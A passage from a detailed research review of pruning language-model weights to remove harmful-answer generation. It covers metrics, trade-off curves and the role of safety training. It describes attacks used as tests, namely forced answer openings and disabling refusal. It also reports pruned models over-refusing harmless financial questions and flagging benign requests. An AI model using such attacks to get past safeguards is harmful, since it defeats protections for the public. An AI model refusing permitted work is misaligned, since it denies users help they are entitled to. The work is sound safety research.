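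Pruning makes this problem worse because a damaged model often writes gibberish, which contains no refusal phrases. A keyword metric counts the gibberish as a successful attack, so pruning that destroyed the harmful ability could appear to have failed. Orgad and colleagues saw this happen when they tested pruned models with very long prompts full of harmful exchanges. In a comparison by Souly and colleagues, the metric overestimated harm even on undamaged models, by an average of 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with human ratings.

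Keyword searches are better for measuring how often a model refuses, but they can still mislead. Searching for "I'm sorry" would greatly overstate how often Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct refused after pruning, because it apologised in 73% of its answers to harmless financial questions but refused only 1.4% of the questions.

Si and colleagues report an unsafe rate, the share of answers that Llama Guard 4 flags as unsafe and that contain no phrase from a refusal list. The list includes the words "illegal" and "unethical". A model could therefore give complete instructions with a warning that they are illegal, and the answer would count as safe.

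In Meta's tests, the classifier, Llama Guard 4, missed nearly a third of unsafe content and wrongly flagged 11% of safe content. These error rates can't apply unchanged to the pruned models, because wrongly flagging 11% of safe answers would alone produce an unsafe rate of about 11%, and Si and colleagues measured less than 2%. Most of the pruned models' answers are refusals, which are probably easy to classify, and the phrase list removes many false alarms. Llama Guard 4 agreed with another judge, GPT5-mini, on 84% of the answers. This agreement is reasonable evidence of a large drop in the unsafe rate, but not of small differences between methods.

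These classifiers also check whether a text breaks a content policy, not whether it helps with the request. When a prompt contains hundreds of harmful exchanges, a model damaged by pruning may repeat parts of them. An earlier version of Llama Guard could flag this output as harmful even though the model had added nothing useful.

### Scoring how useful an answer is

StrongREJECT was designed to fix this. A language model reads the request and the answer, decides whether the answer is a refusal, and rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is:

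score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 5 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.875. A refusal scores 0, and so does gibberish rated lowest for both qualities. The score alone therefore can't show whether a model is unwilling or unable to answer.

Souly and colleagues checked StrongREJECT's scores against people's ratings of 1,361 answers. The average error was 0.08, but this includes many completely harmless answers, which are easy to score. On answers that people considered at least partly harmful, the average error was 0.20, or 0.24 for a smaller version that researchers can run on their own hardware. Pruning may leave a model able to write half-useful answers, which StrongREJECT scores least accurately.

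Orgad and colleagues give examples from models they fine-tuned on harmful answers and then tested with a forced opening. When asked for a tool that generates fake business reviews, the unpruned model wrote a detailed specification and scored 0.95. The pruned model gave only a name and a one-sentence description but still scored 0.81. When asked for a poem praising a genocide, the unpruned model complied and scored 0.36, while the pruned model condemned the genocide and scored 0.47. Orgad and colleagues picked these examples to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how common it is.

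For these tests, Orgad and colleagues added a judge model, Command A, which rates how useful an answer would be to a malicious person from 1 to 10. They told it to rate only what the model added to the forced opening, since the opening may itself contain harmful material. This rating is closer to what we want to measure, but judge models can be biased too. Nguyen and colleagues had three small models rate the general quality of answers on a 10-point scale. Rewriting the answers in a fearful tone, while trying to keep the information the same, lowered the average rating by between 0.4 and 2 points. Command A is much larger and may be less sensitive to tone. Still, Orgad and colleagues introduced it after noticing that StrongREJECT made their pruned models look worse than they were, so an independent check against human ratings would be valuable.

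### Multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) uses multiple-choice questions to test a model's knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, whereas the measures described so far all score the text a model writes. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of 4,157 questions, while *ICCU* (2026) lists subsets that add up to 3,668. The questions avoid the most dangerous information and cover related material, such as the components of a cyberweapon.

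Each question has four options, so a model that guesses at random scores about 25%. If a model can answer a fraction k of the questions correctly and guesses the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k) ÷ 4. A score of 50% then means that it can answer only a third of the questions without guessing, and a score of 25% is consistent with guessing on all of them. A score far below 25% would be suspicious, because the model might be identifying the right answers and avoiding them. It might also be refusing to answer or failing to use the required format.

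Models can also guess the right answer from the options alone. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives an example in which a model is given the options but not the question, and picks the soda can because it is the only drink. Similar guessing may affect WMDP scores. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) examines 28 cybersecurity questions after an attempt to recover unlearned knowledge. Accuracy rose on 21 of them. The correct option was the longest in 11 of those 21 questions, but in only one of the other seven. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that some of the apparent recovery was better guessing. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) made two alternative versions of the biology test to reduce such shortcuts, including one with fill-in answers.

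Even a perfect knowledge test would not show whether pruning has worked. Li, Pan and colleagues argue that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but one with a high score may still be unable to put the steps together. B-TAP targets the writing of harmful answers, so it could succeed without changing a model's WMDP score. WMDP is more relevant to unlearning, where researchers also look at the probabilities a model gives to answers it doesn't choose.

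### Checking what else broke

Orgad and colleagues test each pruned model on 17 ordinary benchmarks covering trivia, reasoning, science, mathematics, code and instruction following. They chose how much to prune partly by trivia accuracy, so the other benchmarks are a fairer test of how much pruning damages the model's general abilities.

Benchmarks like these contain few requests that a cautious model might mistake for harmful ones. Researchers measure such mistakes with over-refusal sets, which consist of harmless requests that look suspicious. Si and colleagues used one to test circuit breaking, a fine-tuning method that scrambles a model's response to harmful requests. Their circuit-broken Mistral-7B gave no unsafe answers and scored 8.16 out of 10 for utility, slightly above the original model's 8.07, but it refused every request in the over-refusal set.

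### The trade-off curve

Pruning more weights usually reduces harm further but also damages utility more, so testing a single pruned model reveals little about how separable the harmful and useful abilities are. Researchers therefore prune the same model by many different amounts, measure harm and utility each time, and plot the results with harm on the horizontal axis and utility on the vertical axis. If harm falls sharply before utility does, the curve bends toward the upper left and the abilities are separable. If both fall in proportion, the points lie roughly along a straight line.

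To summarise the curve, researchers set a utility budget, which is the largest loss of utility they will accept, and find the greatest reduction in harm within it. With a forced opening, the unpruned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has a StrongREJECT score of 0.58 and a trivia accuracy of 0.69. A budget of 0.05 therefore excludes every pruned version with an accuracy below 0.64. The best remaining version reduces the StrongREJECT score by 92.2%, to about 0.05. Doubling the budget increases the reduction only to 94.9%, and doubling it again doesn't increase it further.

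The result depends heavily on the attack. When Orgad and colleagues also disable refusal, the intact model's harm score rises to 0.79. The best reduction within the 0.05 budget is then 82.3%, to about 0.14, while a budget of 0.10 gives a reduction of 97.0%, to about 0.02. The first test made the smaller budget look almost as good as the larger one, partly because increased refusal hid some of the remaining ability.

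Percentages can also mislead when models start from different levels. With only a forced opening, pruning reduces harm by 96.3% in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and by 92.2% in Llama. But the Qwen model's score starts at 0.17 and falls by only 0.16, while Llama's falls by 0.53. The budget is also hard to compare across models, because a loss of 0.05 is about 7% of Llama's trivia accuracy but 15% for a model that starts at 0.33.

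These readings probably make pruning look somewhat better than it is. Orgad and colleagues measured the curves on the 100 AdvBench requests they had set aside for tuning, which resemble the ones they used to choose the weights. Taking the best of many pruned versions also favours any that did well by luck. The utility axis shows only trivia accuracy, so a model could stay within the allowed drop while getting much worse at following instructions, the ordinary ability that suffered most in their wider tests.

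## How much harmful output does pruning remove, and at what cost?

Orgad and colleagues ran their main tests on three instruction-following models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. They tested each model, intact and pruned, in four conditions: no attack, a forced opening, refusal disabled, and both techniques combined. Pruning lowered the StrongREJECT score in all four. The drop means less in conditions where the intact model already refuses nearly everything, because there is little harmful output to remove.

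With no attack, the intact models scored only 0.026 (Llama), 0.088 (Qwen-14B) and 0.095 (Qwen-32B) on English requests from HEx-PHI. Pruning reduced these scores to 0.004, 0.011 and 0.013. The drops are large in percentage terms, but the intact models already rarely helped with these requests.

The harder tests are more informative. The table below gives the largest reduction in the harm score at each utility budget.

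| Model | Attack | Score when intact | Reduction, losing up to 0.05 | Up to 0.10 | Up to 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Forced opening | 0.58 | 92.2% | 94.9% | 94.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Both combined | 0.79 | 82.3% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Forced opening | 0.17 | 96.3% | 96.3% | 96.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Both combined | 0.64 | 95.2% | 96.6% | 97.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Forced opening | 0.21 | 94.0% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
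| Qwen2.5-32B | Both combined | 0.66 | 90.8% | 91.8% | 91.8% |

When trivia accuracy may drop by at most 0.05, pruning with both techniques combined reduces the harm score by 82.3% in Llama (to about 0.14), 95.2% in Qwen-14B (to about 0.03) and 90.8% in Qwen-32B (to about 0.06). Allowing a larger drop lowers Llama's score considerably but makes little difference to the Qwen models, which have almost no measured harm left at the smallest permitted drop.

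These are best-case results because they were measured on the AdvBench requests used for tuning, with a different pruned version for each attack and budget where that helped. A developer would have to choose one version and use it on new requests.

Orgad and colleagues also report scores of this kind from an experiment on where in the model the chosen weights lie. On the 150 HEx-PHI requests, with both techniques combined, the intact Llama scored 0.67 and the pruned version they had settled on scored 0.35, a reduction of just under half. The pruned Qwen-14B scored 0.13 and the pruned Qwen-32B 0.46. If the intact Qwen models score about as high on these requests as on the tuning requests, pruning lowered the score by about 80% in Qwen-14B but only about 30% in Qwen-32B.

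Orgad and colleagues put the standard error of such a score at roughly 0.05, so chance can't explain most of the gap between these results and the table, but the choice of settings might. If they applied their 0.1 limit to the harm score with a forced opening alone, where the intact Qwen-32B scores just 0.21, a light cut would have met it. They did start from a much shorter list of candidate weights for Qwen-32B, relative to its size, than for Llama, so a deeper cut might do better. The tuning requests also resemble the ones used to choose which weights to cut, so some of the gap probably comes from testing on less familiar requests.

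### What the pruned models write instead

Pruned models usually refuse harmful requests when they are able to. With no attack, Llama refused 85% of harmful requests before pruning and 99% afterwards, while Qwen-14B refused nearly all of them both times. Many pruned models also refused after a forced opening. In this test, pruning at the 0.05 budget raised the share of answers containing a refusal or a warning from 35% to 59% for Llama and from 87% to 99% for Qwen-14B.

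When Orgad and colleagues disabled refusal as well, the pruned models sometimes produced broken text. In their four examples, the intact model wrote a step-by-step plan. The pruned Llama wrote only a garbled phrase about the topic not being safe or legal in one example, and a circular, ungrammatical sentence about not giving advice in another. In the other two, the pruned Qwen-14B repeated a single letter. They chose these examples as illustrations, and the average scores show that many other answers, especially from Llama and Qwen-32B, still contained something harmful.

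The judge model Command A also rated the answers' coherence from 0 to 1. With a forced opening, pruning lowered the coherence of Qwen-14B's answers to harmful requests from 0.96 to 0.75, but its trivia answers barely changed, from 0.94 to 0.93. Llama's coherence fell only from 0.72 to 0.69 on harmful requests and stayed at 0.94 on trivia. Qwen-14B therefore lost coherence mainly on the requests that pruning was meant to affect.

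### Would cutting other weights do the same?

The random cuts described earlier, matched to the real ones in number and size, had almost no effect on harmful output in any of the four conditions. But this is an easy test for the real cuts to pass, because very few individual weights in a model this large matter by themselves.

Cutting the next-ranked weights is a harder test of the ranking. It reduced harm, but by less than cutting the top-ranked ones. In Llama, it removed somewhat less harm and damaged instruction following more. In the Qwen models, it removed far less harm but also did less damage to ordinary abilities. The ranking therefore seems to help identify which weights to cut, more so in the Qwen models.

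A third control tests whether B-TAP can isolate any ability, in which case its success with harmful answers would not show that they are special. Orgad and colleagues collected the models' answers to 1,000 trivia questions and used the same procedure to find and cut the weights most responsible for factual recall. In all three models, harmful output fell roughly in proportion to trivia accuracy. So they could not remove the facts while keeping the harmful answers, although they had been able to remove harmful answers while keeping most of the facts.

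A usable harmful answer needs facts and fluent language, but a trivia answer doesn't need anything specific to harm, which makes this asymmetry less surprising. Factual recall is also only one ability, and a very broad one. Pochinkov and Schoots could separate coding from general text to a fair extent, so researchers can partly remove abilities other than producing harmful answers. Orgad and colleagues accept that other abilities may be separable too, but they claim that the method does not separate every ability automatically, and the trivia experiment supports that.

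Cruder damage can make models less safe. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026), researchers removed whole layers from small models to make them cheaper to run. The models refused between 66% and 97% of unsafe requests before pruning, depending on the model family, and between 29% and 51% afterwards. The extra refusals after B-TAP are therefore unlikely to be a side effect of damage in general.

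### Pruning Mistral-7B without gradients

Si and colleagues tested their gradient-free method mainly on Mistral-7B, which often complies with harmful requests without any attack. On HarmBench, 137 of the intact model's answers were unsafe (22.8%, 95% CI 18.0% to 27.8%). After pruning with the beam search, 7 answers were unsafe (1.17%, 95% CI 0.33% to 2.33%), all involving misinformation.

They compared pruning with circuit breaking and two other ways of making the model safer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a model on pairs of answers so that it favours the better one. Goal prioritisation adds a long prompt instructing the model to put safety before helpfulness, and leaves the weights unchanged. In the table below, utility is a judge model's average rating of answers to ordinary questions.

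| Version of Mistral-7B | Unsafe answers | Over-refusal | Utility (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 22.8% | 22.7% | 8.07 |
| DPO | 17.0% | 23.7% | 7.95 |
| Circuit breaking | 0% | 100% | 8.16 |
| Goal prioritisation | 0% | 59.7% | 7.33 |
| Pruned (greedy search) | 1.67% | 46.0% | 6.96 |
| Pruned (beam search) | 1.17% | 46.0% | 7.13 |

Pruning removed much more unsafe output than DPO, but it doubled over-refusal and lowered utility by almost a point, while DPO left both nearly unchanged. Goal prioritisation, which relies on a long prompt, led to fewer unsafe answers and higher utility than pruning, but more over-refusal. The prompt more than doubled the time Mistral-7B took to process its input, from 35 to 81 milliseconds. More important for an open-weight model, anyone who runs it can delete the prompt in seconds, whereas pruned connections stay removed in the published file.

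The comparison with circuit breaking is hard to interpret. The circuit-broken Mistral-7B failed on every harmless request in the over-refusal set, yet circuit breaking didn't reduce unsafe answers on the larger Mistral-Nemo and Mistral-Small. These erratic results may be due more to how Si and colleagues applied the method than to the method itself.

They also pruned six other models with the beam search. LLaVA handles images as well as text, and its safety and utility scores come from image-based tests. The Llama-3 model is a version whose safety training broke down during later fine-tuning.

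| Model | Unsafe answers | Over-refusal | Utility (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo (12 billion weights) | 24.2% → 4.33% | 17.7% → 25.3% | 8.78 → 7.67 |
| Mistral-Small (23 billion) | 15.8% → 3.83% | 16.3% → 24.3% | 8.90 → 8.06 |
| LLaVA (7 billion) | 17.1% → 1.96% | 17.0% → 26.3% | 7.88 → 6.45 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 8.00% → 0.67% | 40.2% → 43.0% | 7.40 → 6.97 |
| Gemma-7B | 5.67% → 1.00% | 42.5% → 65.0% | 7.35 → 6.48 |
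| Llama-3-8B variant | 20.2% → 3.67% | 43.0% → 24.3% | 8.61 → 7.13 |

Unsafe answers fell by at least three-quarters in every model. Utility also fell in every model, by 0.43 to 1.48 points on a 10-point scale. Si and colleagues describe the loss as minimal, which seems an understatement for drops of more than a point. Over-refusal rose in most models, hardly changed in Qwen1.5-7B and fell sharply in the Llama-3 variant, which also lost the most utility.

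The utility ratings may also understate how much over-refusal reduces usefulness. The same judge gave Mistral-7B's answers to the harmless but suspicious-looking requests an average of 7.71 before pruning and 7.73 after it, although the share of refusals had doubled. The judge may rate unnecessary refusals too highly. Alternatively, if Si and colleagues counted refusals with the same phrase list they used for unsafe answers, some of the supposed refusals may be good answers that contain a phrase such as "illegal".

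### Does pruning only make models refuse more?

Pruned models refuse much more often, but they may still be able to write harmful answers as well as before. If so, pruning would amount to a quick form of safety training, and an attacker who disabled the refusal would get the harmful answers back.

Si and colleagues' results for Mistral-7B fit this explanation well. On HarmBench, the refusal rate rose by 37.5 percentage points, from 55.7% to 93.2%, while unsafe answers fell by 21.6 points. The extra refusals are more than enough to account for the whole drop in unsafe answers, and some must have replaced answers that weren't unsafe.

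Among the answers that were not refusals, about half were unsafe before pruning (22.8 out of 44.3 percentage points) and about a sixth afterwards (1.17 out of 6.8). Pruning may also have damaged the model's ability to write harmful answers, but it could equally be that the few requests the pruned model still answered were the mildest ones.

Si and colleagues also compared the model's loss on each token before and after pruning. The loss on harmful requests hardly changed, so the model seems to process them as well as before. The loss on the first token of unsafe answers rose sharply, while the loss on refusal phrases fell. Making that first token less likely is an effective way to prevent the rest of the answer, unless an attacker supplies the token. The loss also rose on some words later in the unsafe answers, such as the name of an explosive, so pruning did more than change how answers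 begin, although these are only a few examples.

Disabling refusal is a more direct test, and Orgad and colleagues ran it on a later version of Mistral-7B, using B-TAP. With a forced opening alone, pruning reduced harm by 65.5% at the 0.05 budget and by 90.4% at the 0.10 budget, while the share of answers with a refusal or warning rose from about 40% to more than 80%. When they also disabled refusal, the reductions shrank to 12.2% and 39.7%, so most of the apparent improvement had come from the model refusing. Si and colleagues used a different pruning method and an earlier version of the model, so their result might hold up better, but there is little reason to assume so without a similar test.

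Unlike Mistral, the three main models kept most of the reduction in harmful output on the tuning requests when Orgad and colleagues disabled refusal, as the first table shows. If pruning had only strengthened refusal, the pruned models should have scored about the same as the intact ones under this attack. Orgad and colleagues attribute the difference to safety training, which they say Mistral did not explicitly receive.

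The results on new requests are less clear-cut. When the attack only forced the opening of the reply, pruning reduced Llama's score from 0.55 to 0.04, which looks like near-total removal. But on the HEx-PHI requests, the score fell only from 0.67 to 0.35 when the attack also disabled refusal. Much of the apparent loss of ability was therefore refusal, although a good part of the ability was lost too. Qwen-14B's score of just 0.13 under the combined attack is the strongest evidence that pruning damaged the ability itself. Qwen-32B scored 0.46, so the damage was fairly small at the chosen settings.

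With a forced opening, pruning cut Qwen-32B's harm score by 94.0%, while the share of answers with a refusal or warning rose only from 87% to 88%. The model may still have refused more often, because that share also counts answers that include a warning but give some help anyway. The intact model must have given some answers of this kind. Its average harm score was 0.21, and the 13% of its answers with no refusal or warning could have contributed at most 0.13, since the maximum score is 1. If pruning turned the helpful answers with warnings into outright refusals, the harm score would fall and the share would not change.

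Models and budgets with larger reductions in harm under a forced opening also tended to show larger increases in refusal (correlation 0.66). Orgad and colleagues take this as a sign that refusal and separability are closely related, but they cite the tests with refusal disabled as evidence that refusal does not explain everything.

Those tests may not have fully disabled refusal. Researchers can confirm that their method works on an intact model, but a pruned model might still refuse by some other route. Llama's garbled phrases about unsafe topics and not giving advice look a lot like the remains of a refusal, though Qwen-14B's repeated letters do not. If the pruned Llama is still partly refusing, it has lost even less ability than the drop from 0.67 to 0.35 suggests.

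### What ordinary users would lose

The pruned models perform slightly but consistently worse than the originals on standard benchmarks. Orgad and colleagues report that trivia accuracy fell from 0.68 to 0.64 in Llama and from 0.69 to 0.65 in Qwen-14B. Average accuracy on a set of language and reasoning benchmarks fell from 0.63 to 0.58 in Llama and from 0.66 to 0.62 in Qwen-14B. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 6.8 to 7.1 in Llama and from 5.2 to 5.6 in Qwen-14B. Matched random cuts did not cause these losses.

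Instruction following declined more than the other abilities, possibly because a model that writes a harmful answer on request is also following an instruction. Writing harmful answers and following instructions may therefore share weights that the protected list does not fully cover.

General benchmarks contain few questions that are harmless but close to a forbidden topic. To test how models answer such questions, Orgad and colleagues generated ordinary questions about financial advice, a subject on which models learn to refuse some requests, such as those about insider trading. They sorted the answers by whether they were long, contained an apology or were refusals.

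| Model | Long answers | Answers with an apology | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.4% → 12.1% | 0% → 0% | 2.3% → 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 98.7% → 93.3% | 0% → 73.0% | 0% → 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 98.8% → 89.7% | 0% → 45.9% | 0% → 0.5% |

The pruned Llama is nearly useless for this purpose, even though its trivia accuracy fell by only four points. The Qwen models mostly apologise and then answer, which is irritating but much less serious. Some answers also became slightly less coherent.

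Orgad and colleagues attribute the problem to shared weights, so cutting those behind forbidden financial advice also affects the permitted kind. If so, a developer might reduce the problem by adding harmless financial questions to the examples used to choose which weights to protect, but this would leave some harmful ability in place. Finding every other subject with the same problem would be harder. Medicine, chemistry and computer security seem likely candidates because legitimate questions in these subjects can look very similar to dangerous ones.

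Pruning also made the models more likely to label harmless requests as harmful. Orgad and colleagues gave the models harmful requests and harmless counterparts, and asked for a yes or no on whether each was harmful. The intact Llama wrongly labeled 2% of the harmless requests as harmful, compared with 32% for the pruned Llama. In Qwen-14B, this error rate rose from about zero to 8%, and the share of harmful requests it correctly identified fell from 99% to 90%.

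False alarms on this scale would matter for content moderation, where most messages are harmless. Suppose a platform receives 10,000 messages, 100 of which are harmful. At the rates in this test, the intact Llama would catch 99 of the 100 and wrongly flag 198 others, while the pruned Llama would catch all 100 and wrongly flag 3,168. Real messages would probably cause fewer false alarms, because few harmless ones resemble harmful requests as closely as those in the test.

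Orgad and colleagues had to supply a neutral opening for the models' answers to get these judgements. Without it, the pruned Llama refused 18% of the yes-or-no questions and the pruned Qwen-14B refused 91%. Both pruned models also refused almost every request to explain why something was harmful. Before pruning, Llama had refused half of those requests and Qwen-14B had refused 1%.

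## Why do different kinds of harm depend on the same few weights?

Orgad and colleagues found that different kinds of harmful answers depend at least partly on the same weights, even though writing malware, for example, takes very different knowledge from writing hate speech. When they cut the weights behind one kind, the model also produced less of the others. They think safety training is the cause, since it teaches a model to respond to very different requests in the same way. The evidence for shared weights is fairly good, but the explanation is much less certain.

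### Cutting the weights for one harm and testing another

Orgad and colleagues used harmful answers from one category to choose which weights to prune, then tested the pruned model on requests from another. They had to be careful because categories overlap. For example, a request for malware that steals personal data also involves a privacy violation, so using it to choose weights would partly target privacy too.

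They therefore had the judge model Command A assign each AdvBench request to every category that fitted. To test transfer from malware to privacy, for example, they kept the requests that involved malware but not privacy, and checked by hand that no privacy requests remained. They also removed malware requests from the privacy section of HEx-PHI before testing on it. This filtering left some pairs of categories with fewer than 50 examples for pruning. They skipped those pairs because pruning with so few often damaged the model's ordinary abilities.

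Researchers tested the pruned models with refusal disabled and the opening of each response forced. Cutting the weights for one category of harm substantially reduced harmful output in almost every other category they tested. In Llama, for example, cutting the malware weights also reduced adult content, hate speech and instructions for physical harm.

Knowledge of malware doesn't help a model write hate speech, so the shared weights probably do something more general that both kinds of answer need. They might represent harmfulness as a concept, or help the model continue an answer that safety training discourages. They might even support a format, such as step-by-step criminal instructions, that is rare in the ordinary examples. The transfer experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities.

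Discussing earlier results in a February 2026 seminar, lead author Orgad said that transfer looked strongest in Qwen-14B because the pruned model produced only gibberish in response to harmful requests, while Qwen-32B remained more coherent and scored somewhat higher for harm. If pruning makes a model break down whenever a request looks harmful, harm will fall in every category, even if the categories otherwise have little in common.

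Orgad also confirmed that the team could not fully remove refusal without severely damaging the model, so some of the transfer may come from refusal rather than lost ability.

An earlier title of the paper by Orgad and colleagues referred to a "Distinct, Unified Mechanism", while the current title calls the mechanism "Shared Across Harm Types". The new wording fits the evidence better, because malware and hate speech can share some essential weights and still rely on many others that they don't share.

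### How much the lists of weights overlap

If several kinds of harm depend on the same weights, the lists of weights chosen for them should overlap. Orgad and colleagues measured this with the Jaccard index:

Jaccard index = weights on both lists ÷ weights on at least one list

Suppose two lists of 10 weights have 4 in common. Together they contain 16 different weights, so the index is 4 ÷ 16 = 0.25. Identical lists have an index of 1, and lists with nothing in common have an index of 0.

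In all three main models, the lists of weights for two harmful categories overlapped more with each other than with the list for trivia questions. In Qwen-14B, the overlap between malware and physical harm was substantial, while the overlap with trivia was close to zero. Chance can't explain the overlap between the harmful categories, because if each list contained one weight in 100,000, chosen at random, the expected overlap index would be about 1 in 200,000.

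However, trivia is an easy comparison. B-TAP leaves weights that matter for ordinary instructions off the harmful lists, which probably excludes many that harmful and trivia answers would share. Trivia answers also tend to be shorter than harmful ones. Harmless code would be a better comparison for malware. Asked at the seminar whether pruning the malware weights affected ordinary coding, Orgad said she had not yet tested it. The team later found that pruning based on all the harm categories together left coding ability largely intact, but comparing the malware and coding lists would show more directly how many weights the two share.

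The Jaccard index can also mislead when one list of weights is much longer than the other. To disable refusal, Orgad and colleagues cut weights that work against harmful answers, while an earlier method cuts about 2,600 times as many. They report a 0.02% overlap between the two lists in Llama and describe it as near zero. But even if the longer list contained every weight on the shorter one, the index would be only about 0.04%. If the 0.02% is a Jaccard index, roughly half of the shorter list is on the longer one. This problem should matter less when comparing harm categories, as long as their lists are similar in length.

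### Did safety training bring the weights together?

Safety training teaches a model to refuse requests for computer viruses and racist jokes in much the same way, which gives it a reason to group them that pretraining doesn't obviously provide. Orgad and colleagues suggest that this training concentrates the ability to write harmful answers into fewer weights and makes those weights easier to separate from the ones used for ordinary tasks. They call this mechanistic compression. It would help explain why pruning made models more reluctant to give harmless financial advice, since models also learn to refuse some financial requests.

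Researchers tested the idea by comparing the trade-off curves of pretrained models with those of aligned versions, which had also received instruction and safety training. With a forced opening and a utility budget of 0.05, pruning reduced harm by 92.2% in the aligned Llama-3.1-8B but only 47.5% in the pretrained version. Refusal explains some of this gap but probably not all of it, because pruning still reduced harm by 82.3% in the aligned model with refusal disabled.

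The difference between the pretrained and aligned versions was much smaller in the Qwen models. Pruning reduced harm by 93.5% in the pretrained 14B model and 96.3% in the aligned one, and by 93.4% and 94.0% in the corresponding 32B models. Orgad and colleagues point out that the pretrained Qwen models already refuse some requests, which suggests that their pretraining data included safety examples. With a forced opening, 48% of the pretrained 14B model's answers and 40% of the pretrained 32B model's contained a refusal or a warning.

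This is plausible, but how often a model refuses before pruning doesn't predict how separable its harmful ability is. An early version of OLMo-3-7B refused or gave warnings in 45% of its answers, yet pruning reduced its harm score by only 46.4% at the same budget. The models differed more after pruning, when refusals and warnings rose to 96% in the pretrained Qwen-32B and fell to 13% in the early OLMo.

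OLMo's developers published its training data and versions of the model from each stage of training, so Orgad and colleagues could follow the change within a single model. The table shows the largest reduction in harm at a budget of 0.10. Orgad and colleagues disabled refusal only in the last three versions, which had learned to follow instructions.

| OLMo-3-7B after | Harm reduction, forced opening | Harm reduction, refusal also disabled | Answers with a refusal or warning, forced opening |
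|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 47.1% | Not tested | 33% → 8% |
| Mid-training | 54.7% | Not tested | 45% → 13% |
| Training on long texts | 77.6% | Not tested | 50% → 50% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.4% | 38.5% | 46% → 96% |
| Preference optimisation | 98.0% | 94.1% | 79% → 99% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 95.6% | 87% → 98% |

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning rewards it for good answers of its own. The preference optimisation stage used DPO.

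Separability seems to grow steadily throughout training when the test only forces the opening of the model's answer. When refusal is disabled, separability jumps from 38.5% to 94.1% at preference optimisation. The models had similar harm scores in this test before pruning (0.60 and 0.64), so different starting points don't fully explain the jump. Orgad and colleagues infer that training first teaches the model to refuse, which pruning can strengthen, and later reorganises the weights that produce harmful answers.

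Mistral-7B-Instruct learned to follow instructions without explicit safety training. Like OLMo after supervised fine-tuning, it loses more than half of the reduction once it can no longer refuse. This suggests that learning to follow instructions isn't enough to make the harmful ability separable.

Reinforcement learning, which included no further refusal training, added little. At the stricter budget of 0.05, the reduction with refusal disabled was smaller after reinforcement learning (72.8%) than before it (83.1%).

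These results fit the hypothesis well, but none of them comes from a controlled experiment. Each version of OLMo had received more training than the one before, as well as different training. A proper test would give two copies of one model the same amount of preference training, with safety examples for only one of them. Without that test, the jump could be due to preference optimisation in general, or to more training.

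In the seminar, Orgad called the question of cause the "most shaky part" of the work and said it was very hard to separate the effect of safety training from that of further training. OLMo's data already included safety examples during mid-training, but the trade-off did not clearly improve until the model had trained on long texts, a stage that used a subset of the same safety examples. An audience member suggested that the other data in that stage might have been of higher quality.

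The correlation of 0.656 between the reduction in harm and the increase in refusal is also weaker evidence than it may seem. One measure accounts for only about 43% of the variation in the other. The data points are also far from independent, because Orgad and colleagues count each of 14 models at three budgets, and several of the 14 are versions of the same model.

These experiments are meant to explain why different kinds of harm depend on the same weights, but they measure only how well pruning can separate harmful answers from trivia. A model could use different weights for malware and hate speech and still keep both separate from trivia. Orgad and colleagues report transfer between harms only for their three main models, which are all aligned. Repeating that experiment at each stage of OLMo's training would show whether different harms come to share more weights as they become easier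 to separate from trivia.

The compression may also depend on how developers train models to decline harmful requests. An audience member noted that some developers now train models to steer these requests toward harmless ones instead of refusing outright, which might spread the behaviour across more weights. Orgad expected the compression to remain because the model still has to decide whether to comply, but had not tested this.

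### Larger models

Harmful generation also seems easier to separate from other abilities in larger models. Orgad and colleagues pruned aligned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and tested them with a forced opening. They could not reduce harm in the smallest model without a similar loss of trivia accuracy. They could in the 7B model, but it still lost significant accuracy. The two largest models had the best trade-offs between reducing harm and preserving accuracy.

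A larger model may have more room to devote separate weights to separate abilities. But a forced opening alone doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from refusal. With refusal disabled, pruning worked slightly better in the 14B model than in the 32B model, so the trend doesn't clearly continue beyond 14 billion weights. Extrapolating from these results to models many times larger would be risky.

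Orgad and colleagues think scale also has a disadvantage. If different kinds of harmful ability share more weights in larger models, pruning weights to remove one kind is more likely to affect the others. This could be a problem for a developer who wants a model to stop giving instructions for making weapons but still write violent fiction, though it wouldn't matter to one who wants to remove every kind.

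### Is there one place to cut?

In the seminar, Orgad described the pruned weights as a bottleneck for generating harmful answers. If all harmful answers passed through one bottleneck, cutting the weights in a few neighbouring blocks should stop them. The team later tested whether the bottleneck is in a particular part of the model.

From the full list of weights to cut, the researchers cut only those within a continuous stretch of blocks. A stretch counted as a success if its harm score came within 0.05 of the score for the full cut. They tried each half of the model first. If one half succeeded, they kept dividing and trimming it until it no longer worked. If neither did, they tried every other stretch of half the model's length, then looked for a shorter stretch inside the best one. They decided in advance to call a mechanism localised only if it fitted within a quarter of the blocks.

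The refusal weights met this standard easily. Cutting them in only five to seven consecutive blocks, around the middle of the model or a little above it, made the models about as harmful as cutting them in every block. The weights behind harmful answers did not meet the standard in any model. The table gives harm scores with refusal disabled and a forced opening, so a lower score means a more effective cut.

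| Model | Blocks needed to disable refusal | Harm score, full cut | First half only | Second half only | Best stretch of half the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 of 32 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
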